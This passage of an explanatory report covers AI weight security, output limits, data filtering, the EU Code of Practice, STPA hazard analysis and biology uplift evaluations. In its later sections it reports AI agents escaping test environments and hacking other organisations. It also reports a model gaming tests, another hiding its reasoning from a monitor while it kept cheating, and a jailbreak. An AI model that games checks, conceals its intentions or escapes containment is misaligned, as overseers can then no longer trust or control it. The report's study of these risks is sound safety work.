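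Level 3 is the first to treat employees as a possible threat. At this level, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. No more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so it would not meet these rules.

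The upper levels also apply defence in depth strictly. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Extra spending on one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent network security can still lose its model through a forgotten second copy or a bribed engineer.

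RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where developers stood in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times described security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an account of that article, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Another account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both below level 3. The sources are unnamed, so the difference between "at" and "just below" is too fine to rely on.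 Either way, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company will need to "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, and the first on its list is preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. However, its formal commitments have become more conditional. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company now argues that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. One of these commitments concerns a RAND security level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,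 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the 2026 policy names level 4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive. A thief who wants a frontier model can steal one from whichever leading company has the weakest security, so one company's spending on security does little to protect the public if its rivals stay at level 3. But if every company waits for the others, none will reach level 4.

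RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, to give the government the option of level 5 protection if that became strategically important. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), another team has begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres.

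### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large and answers are very small. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. A limit on outgoing data can therefore let answers through while making the weights very slow to copy. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate:

time = size / rate

Copying one terabyte at 1 megabyte per second takes 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years. By then the company would have had plenty of time to notice the traffic, and the stolen model would be out of date.

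RAND suggests even stricter limits. At level 3, staff who run their own code might be limited to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take more than a century. At level 4, a limit of, for example, 5% a year would apply to all connections combined. Hardware, such as a slow cable, would enforce this limit, so an attacker who took over a server couldn't switch it off as they could a software limit.

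These margins are smaller than they look, because a thief does not need the whole file. A model still works fairly well if each weight takes up 4 bits instead of the more common 16, which cuts one terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions shrink the file to 62.5 gigabytes and shorten the 3.2 years to about 72 days. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size.

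The number of accounts matters too. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher gets 1 gigabyte of output a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy out the reduced file in about five weeks.

A limit on the volume of outgoing data is hardest to apply to a popular public service. If 10,000 people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers alone total 2 megabytes per second, or a terabyte in less than six days. For such a service, the company also has to make sure that only answers can leave, and watch for unusual patterns. Perhaps for this reason, RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they need not disrupt legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

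### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during the calculation. The processor sets aside an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The hardware then produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running there, a step called attestation. If the program is the approved one, the weights can enter in encrypted form. The isolated area holds the only key, and the approved program outputs only the model's answers.

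RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step to take, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. Gekker and colleagues report that by 2026 Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology into everyday use. Most of this work covers models while they answer questions, not while they are being trained. Secrecy also hinders the defenders, because staff investigating a suspected break-in cannot look inside the isolated area either.

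Even the best of these systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues therefore describe a more radical design, the secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights, do all the calculations inside, and erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. It would have no operating system and could not run general-purpose programs. It would receive requests and return answers, with no internal path from the weights to the output. A device this simple would have fewer places to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

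Nobody has built such a module. Similar sealed devices already protect encryption keys, but they contain fairly simple chips. This module would have to hold the equivalent of a full AI processor. Leading firms' estimates of the time needed to develop a casing that could resist a state's engineers range from 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away from regular use.

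Even a perfect module would give out answers that a rival could learn from. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another until it behaves in much the same way. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. Research methods can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of them, unlike weights, can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

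### Why small budgets achieve little

Experts in both rankings rated protecting weights as important but hard to advance cheaply, partly because of equipment costs. The defender also has to close every route to the weights at about the same time, so closing only half of them may provide much less than half the protection. The opponents are well funded too. The US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, while the 2025 survey question was about what researchers could achieve with $10 million.

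Level 4 would also slow a company down. RAND wants the security team to be able to veto product decisions, and a grant to an outside researcher cannot provide that authority. Testing is also difficult because no commercial red team can fully imitate the most capable states, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge. A company could therefore spend a great deal and still not know whether it had reached level 5. Small grants are more useful for shared tools, such as a common format for attestation or measurements of how much confidential computing slows a model down.

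### Weights published on purpose

The developer of an open-weight model gives up these protections deliberately, and nobody can recall the copies. Any safeguard has to be inside the weights and has to survive attempts to train it away. Most do not. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a different team from the one behind the expert survey, note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing methods. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

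Researchers tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never been trained on dangerous material. They filtered out biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A first filter searched every training document for terms from a list and passed those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small language model then estimated whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

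The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For another, they used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training set. For a third, they used the same filtered main training set, but in the final stage of training they used the second filter to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, which cut the share discarded at that stage from 9% to about 5%.

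The filtered models' ignorance was difficult to measure. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, although random guessing among four options gives 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

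O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the biology that had been left out of their training. The models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. This is still limited protection, because the retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good training text, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They did not test how much an attacker could achieve with cheaper material.

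### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove an ability after a model has acquired it. In circuit breaking, the form that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, developers train small additions to the network. When the model reads harmful text, the additions push its internal activity in an unrelated direction, so that it can no longer make use of what it knows. When the model reads harmless text, they leave its activity as it was. The two approaches fail in different places:

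| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Helps | Helps slightly more |
| Questions without options to compare | Helps slightly more | Helps |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Still works | Soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on the unwanted biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| A document that contains the answer | Fails | Works |
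| Fine-tuning and such a document together | Fails | Fails |

The result in the third row is the most damaging for unlearning, because a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could accidentally remove the safeguard. Earlier work by Jain and colleagues suggests that this happens because fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leave the ability intact, so a little more training can bring it back. A filtered model has much less underlying ability for further training to restore.

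Filtering can keep a model from learning a fact, but the model can still use that fact if someone supplies it, and an agent with web access could look it up. Combining both methods made the models more resistant to several attacks, but the combination still failed against an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied document. The experiments involved only small models without chat training, and they measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make anything.

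Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

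Hacking may be an awkward case between these two. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes its own model weights, points out in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) that the skills a model uses to find and fix software flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. Even if a developer removed cyberattack material from the training data, the model might therefore still learn much of the ability from ordinary programming.

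Filtering training data is useful for closed models too, because it is one of the few safeguards that remain in place if the weights are stolen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive biology out of its model and let trusted scientists connect the model to a separate database. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database.

A small budget can also help improve filters. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight models. Its list of open questions includes how to find hazardous text without discarding large amounts of ordinary science, and how to make safeguards last through later training.

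### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders cannot properly study a model without access to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues could test how well filtering holds up only because they could retrain their models, and they published the models so that others could do the same. Supporters also argue that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so if all weights stay secret, a handful of companies will decide who may use the technology and for what. High security concentrates this power further, since level 3 already limits direct access to a few dozen people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe an open letter from the summer of 2026 that stressed the importance of open-weight models.

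Opponents reply that publishing weights is irreversible. When the US government objected to a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic could withdraw the model, add a filter and restore access within weeks. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a model after publishing its weights can do none of this, and cannot see who is using it. Developers can publish a closed model's weights later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain.

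Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning what a new model makes possible beyond what people can already do. Publishing a model weaker than those already available for download adds little danger, but the first open model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would add a great deal. A developer also achieves less by withholding its weights if others publish theirs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open weights, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

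RAND recommends that developers base the decision to publish a model on whether its risks justify controlling access to it, so not every model would need protecting. For an open-weight model, assessing those risks means testing what it can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, because people may use a modified version.

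## Listing risks before they occur

A developer can test a model only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The EU's AI Act now requires companies with the most capable models to identify, assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

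Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months. In a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they said they expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

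### From a fixed list to scenarios

Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced abilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Four such risks are on every company's list from the start:

| Specified risk | What the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive, or contributes to an accident |
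| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale |
| Harmful manipulation | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The company must then search for other risks. Suppose it is about to release a model that millions of people will use as a companion. It starts from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, so the company puts these on a draft list. It consults research, reports of incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

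Next, the company analyses how quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and what could cause it. The cause may be what the model can do (persuade people), what it tends to do (make things up) or the conditions of its use (millions of users and little human oversight). The company then has some discretion in deciding whether the risk is systemic. For example, if older, weaker chatbots harm lonely users just as much, the company could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced abilities and drop it, however serious the harm.

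For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but doesn't define "appropriate". The choice of scenarios affects later tests, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who misuse it in the scenario. A company that imagines only a lone student can therefore run a weaker test than one that imagines ten professional hackers.

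### What companies must document

The company records the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes how the company searched for risks beyond the four specified ones, what it assumed about the model's use, and how it thinks each harm could unfold. The company must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. For each relevant test, the report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results themselves.

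Under the European Commission's Code, a company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. A serious incident or a near miss can require an earlier update. The company keeps detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years. It has to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may be unable to tell a thorough search for risks from a superficial one.

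### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can request information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

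The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it may not have the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The first formal cases may concern what companies do before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether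 it covers these incidents, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this broader reading, because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development as well as after release.

### Hazard lists and bow-tie diagrams

The Code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling but does not prescribe a method. Engineers in older industries have several, and the simplest is a taxonomy, an organised list of known hazards that a team goes through item by item. The Code's appendix is a taxonomy, and researchers have compiled larger ones, such as the AI Risk Repository. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the strengths and weaknesses of such methods. Taxonomies reduce blind spots and give different teams a common vocabulary, but they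 take a long time to develop and can look more complete than they are.

A bow-tie diagram shows how one bad event could happen and what could follow. For an agent that tidies an architecture firm's shared files, the event in the middle might be "the agent deletes a drawing the firm needs". Lines on the left connect it to causes, such as a vague request or an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document. Lines on the right connect it to consequences, such as a missed deadline or a lawsuit. The team marks each safeguard on the line it is meant to block. An approval step belongs on the left because it can prevent the deletion, and a backup belongs on the right because it limits the damage. The diagram makes it easy to see if the same approval step is the only safeguard on every line on the left.

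### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Bow-ties work best when one event leads to the next in a fairly simple chain. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is for accidents that arise from interactions between parts, even when each part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which causes the sensors to signal a touchdown. The computer then registers the craft as landed and disables the thrusters while it is still in the air. A more reliable computer would not help, because it would respond to the same false signal.

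Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first names the losses people want to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that will cause a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The second step is to map who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. Third, the analyst checks four ways each command could be unsafe: it is missing, it is harmful when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen.

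#### An agent that can delete files

The architecture firm's agent makes a small example. The owner has asked it to "clear out old drafts" because storage is running low.

1. **Loss and hazard.** The loss is work that the firm cannot replace. The hazard is that a file somebody still needs has no recoverable copy. This does no harm if nobody ever asks for the file, but in the worst case a client wants it the next morning. Reversing the hazard gives the basic safety constraint: every file that somebody still needs must have a recoverable copy.
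2. **Control.** The owner instructs the agent, and the agent sends delete commands to the storage system. The storage system returns a list of file names and dates. The agent tells the owner how much space it has freed.
3. **Unsafe actions.** The analyst applies the four prompts to the delete command:

| Prompt | How it could create the hazard |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent deletes nothing, storage fills up and the nightly backup fails |
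| Harmful when given | The agent deletes the only copy of a drawing in use |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an original before the system has finished copying it |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | The agent clears the old drafts and carries on into current projects |

4. **Conditions.** The analyst takes the second row and asks what would allow it. The drawing's name contains "old", and nobody has opened it for a year, so the agent believes that nobody needs it. The list does not show that a current project uses the drawing. The agent has the owner's full permissions, so the storage system obeys. Deletion is permanent, and the agent's report mentions only the space it has freed, so nobody notices in time.

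The most useful requirement is that the agent's delete command must move a file to a holding folder for 30 days, and that the agent must have no permission to empty the folder. This protects the drawing even if the agent misjudges it. It also covers the third and fourth rows, although the owner should still be able to stop the agent. The first row needs a separate requirement, such as an alarm when storage is 90% full. The holding folder makes this requirement more urgent because files in it still take up space.

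Telling the agent to "be careful with important files" would leave the decision to the same agent that held the wrong belief. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue for enforcing such requirements with software outside the agent that checks each command before it runs. They applied an adapted form of STPA to a calendar agent and found that, when a medical appointment clashed with a meeting, the agent could reveal the appointment in an email to colleagues. The analysis produced a rule that no email may contain details private to someone other than the recipient. They then had a program search every sequence of actions, up to a set length, in a simplified model of the system. It quickly found leaks without the rule, but none once the rule was added. This proves only that the rule works in the model, and in practice it works only if someone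 has correctly labelled the appointment as private.

STPA takes skilled people and time, but possibly less than its reputation suggests. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that catching the defects they found at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though it made this judgement knowing which incidents had occurred. Language models could take over some of the work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses them this way. The paper also applies STPA to the tool, and one hazard it found was that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved the errors in it.

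### How a safety case uses the results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For an AI agent that tidies a firm's files, the main claim might be that it can do so without an unacceptable risk of losing work. Smaller claims support this one, each covering an unsafe action, such as "the agent cannot permanently delete a file". The evidence for that claim would include the agent's permission settings and a test in which the firm deletes files through the agent and tries to recover them. If the firm recovers all 300 files deleted in the test, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar deletions would be permanent.

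STPA supplies the list of smaller claims and links each one to a loss, so a reviewer can see which claims lack evidence. But evidence for these claims, however strong, does not cover a hazard that nobody listed. Mylius argues that a company cannot be highly confident in a safety case unless it searched for hazards systematically. The safety frameworks of leading AI companies describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none describes a systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to one published safety case and found causes that a less structured search might miss. No second team searched the same system without STPA, so the paper does not show how much the method adds.

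The Model Report resembles a safety case because it has to justify releasing the model and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. For the firm's agent, one such condition would be somebody giving it permission to empty the holding folder.

### Systems without a fixed purpose

The file agent was easy to analyse because it had one job and one dangerous command. Many traditional methods depend on this kind of simplicity. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take a quantity such as the flow through a pipe and ask what would happen if there were none, or if there were more or less than the design intends. In failure mode and effects analysis, they divide a machine into parts and ask how each could fail. A general-purpose model has no single intended output against which to define "more" or "less", and nobody can divide its billions of weights into parts with known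 jobs. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that methods developed for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to such models.

The first difficulty is defining what the system is for. A standard analysis covers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a general-purpose model. The model's abilities also change when a customer retrains it or connects it to new tools. The developer may know little about the hospital or bank using the model, and the customer may know little about the model itself. Either can assume that the other has checked for hazards that arise only when the model is used in that setting. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks focus more on what models can do than on where and how people use them.

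Past accidents are a less useful guide to risk in AI than in older industries. AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most common or most severe. They also contain nothing about harms that have not happened yet. Many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how often they fail in everyday use.

Without such data, developers struggle to say how much risk is acceptable. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which show that a model could contribute to a harm but not how likely the harm is. Some companies compare a new model's risk with that of earlier models or competitors' products. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If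 each model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

They deliberately offer no solutions. Doshi and colleagues recommend giving agents narrower jobs, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. This is only a partial answer because it doesn't help the developer of the underlying model, which still has to serve thousands of different agents.

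### The evidence dilemma

Even a good list contains risks that may never occur. Governments and companies that act early may spend money on a harmless problem or block useful products, but if they wait for proof, they may get it only once the harm has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would halve the chance of an accident that would cost €2 billion. It is worth buying if

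*p* × 0.5 × €2 billion > €10 million

where *p* is the yearly probability of the accident without the safeguard. The inequality holds when *p* is above 1%. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, the calculation cannot settle the matter, and the decision depends on whom to believe.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as a precaution, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could call this a false alarm, and supporters could reply that the delay gave others time to prepare. Sexual deepfakes show the harm that can come from acting late. By the time UNICEF estimated how many children they had affected, the tools used to make them could no longer be withdrawn.

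Waiting makes the most sense when early harms are small and reversible, because each one provides evidence without doing too much damage, and the least when the first clear case could be a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code has a recital endorsing the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Companies should therefore consider where current trends in capability and adoption are heading when they identify risks.

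Under the Code, companies also divide each specified risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached. They describe in advance which safeguards that tier would require and estimate when their models will reach it. A company can therefore commit to an expensive safeguard without paying for it until a test shows that it is needed. The weakness is that the test may not detect the dangerous ability before somebody uses it.

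### How earlier lists fared

The 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues predicted reward hacking, which has since occurred in much the way it described. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was rewarded during training when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the tests pass without writing code that worked, much like the agenda's hypothetical cleaning robot that disabled its camera.

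Other risks on the list also occurred. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) reported an example of distributional shift in medicine: the system performed worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. Accidental file deletion by coding agents resembles the example of the robot that knocked over a vase. Doshi and colleagues name it among the risks that many developers accept when they let agents work with little oversight. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, fits the original paper's broader warning about work that people cannot easily check.

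The agenda did not predict that models would write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which turned out to be useful for monitoring them. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one given only the model's actions caught 60%. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

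The largest gaps concern harm that people cause deliberately. The 2016 agenda set misuse aside, so it did not cover fraud, sexual deepfakes or help with weapons. None of the three agendas from 2015 to 2021 lists prompt injection, because researchers wrote them before assistants based on language models were reading people's email. Even in 2025, the Code included intimate images made without consent only as an example in its wider search for risks, although children were already being harmed. The Code's four specified risks are mostly potential catastrophes, and a company that concentrates on them could again neglect less spectacular harms that are already common.

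Listing a risk also does not prevent it. The Code listed loss of control as a risk and recommended isolating models from other systems a year before the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments.

This record probably makes the forecasters look better than they were. A category as broad as "negative side effects" is likely to match something eventually, and the 2016 agenda gave no dates or probabilities that could have proved it wrong. The time estimates the Code requires are easier to check. If a company expects its models to reach the next tier in 2028 and they reach it in 2027, the AI Office will know the estimate was a year too late.

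## Testing for dangerous abilities before release

A company that promises stronger safeguards for more dangerous models needs to find out which models are more dangerous. It uses dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a firm's network.

The developer starts from a threat model, for example a person with a science degree who wants to make a known weapon. Capability tests, usually questions or computer tasks, check whether the model can provide the information that person would need. An uplift study then compares how well people do the risky task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model. If 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and 15% with both the internet and the model, the risk ratio is 15/5 = 3. The developer compares the results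 with its risk thresholds and decides who may use the model and with which safeguards.

### Biology: from written questions to the laboratory

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that April, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert backing, create a new weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

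Written questions are the easiest evidence to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Experts averaged 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Anthropic treats matching the experts' average as notable, but evaluators now learn little when a new model does so, because two successive models have more than doubled that average.

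If a model beats virologists on a virology test, a novice who uses it might be able to do a virologist's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

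The participants received no training or written procedures. They attempted five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

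| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

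A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The interval in the first row runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the main result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

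The last row comes from an analysis the researchers added after the main result. In that analysis, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86%, and an average effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices modest help, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

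### Why written scores and laboratory results diverge

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where experts' scores were available.

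Laboratory work depends on manual skill and a trained eye, which a chatbot cannot pass on in text. This may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Yet growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, and more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where AI showed the clearest benefit. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, so their errors mattered as well as the participants' skill.

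Novices also have trouble recognising such errors. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can often recognise a wrong answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Hong and colleagues give reasons why their result could underestimate or overestimate real risk. They tested 2025 models with participants who had four hours of training in using them, and both the models and their users are likely to improve. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants skipped several obstacles that a real attacker would face.

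Anthropic ran a different kind of uplift study on Mythos Preview, asking biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory plan for making a difficult but already published virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial, ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, so small differences between groups of this size may be due to chance or different trial conditions. Nobody wrote a plan free of these errors, and Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8.

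More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and rated its usefulness to an attacker from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model provided specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had decided that this score would be a meaningful sign of the first threshold. Since another test had fallen short of its mark, Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had passed the threshold.

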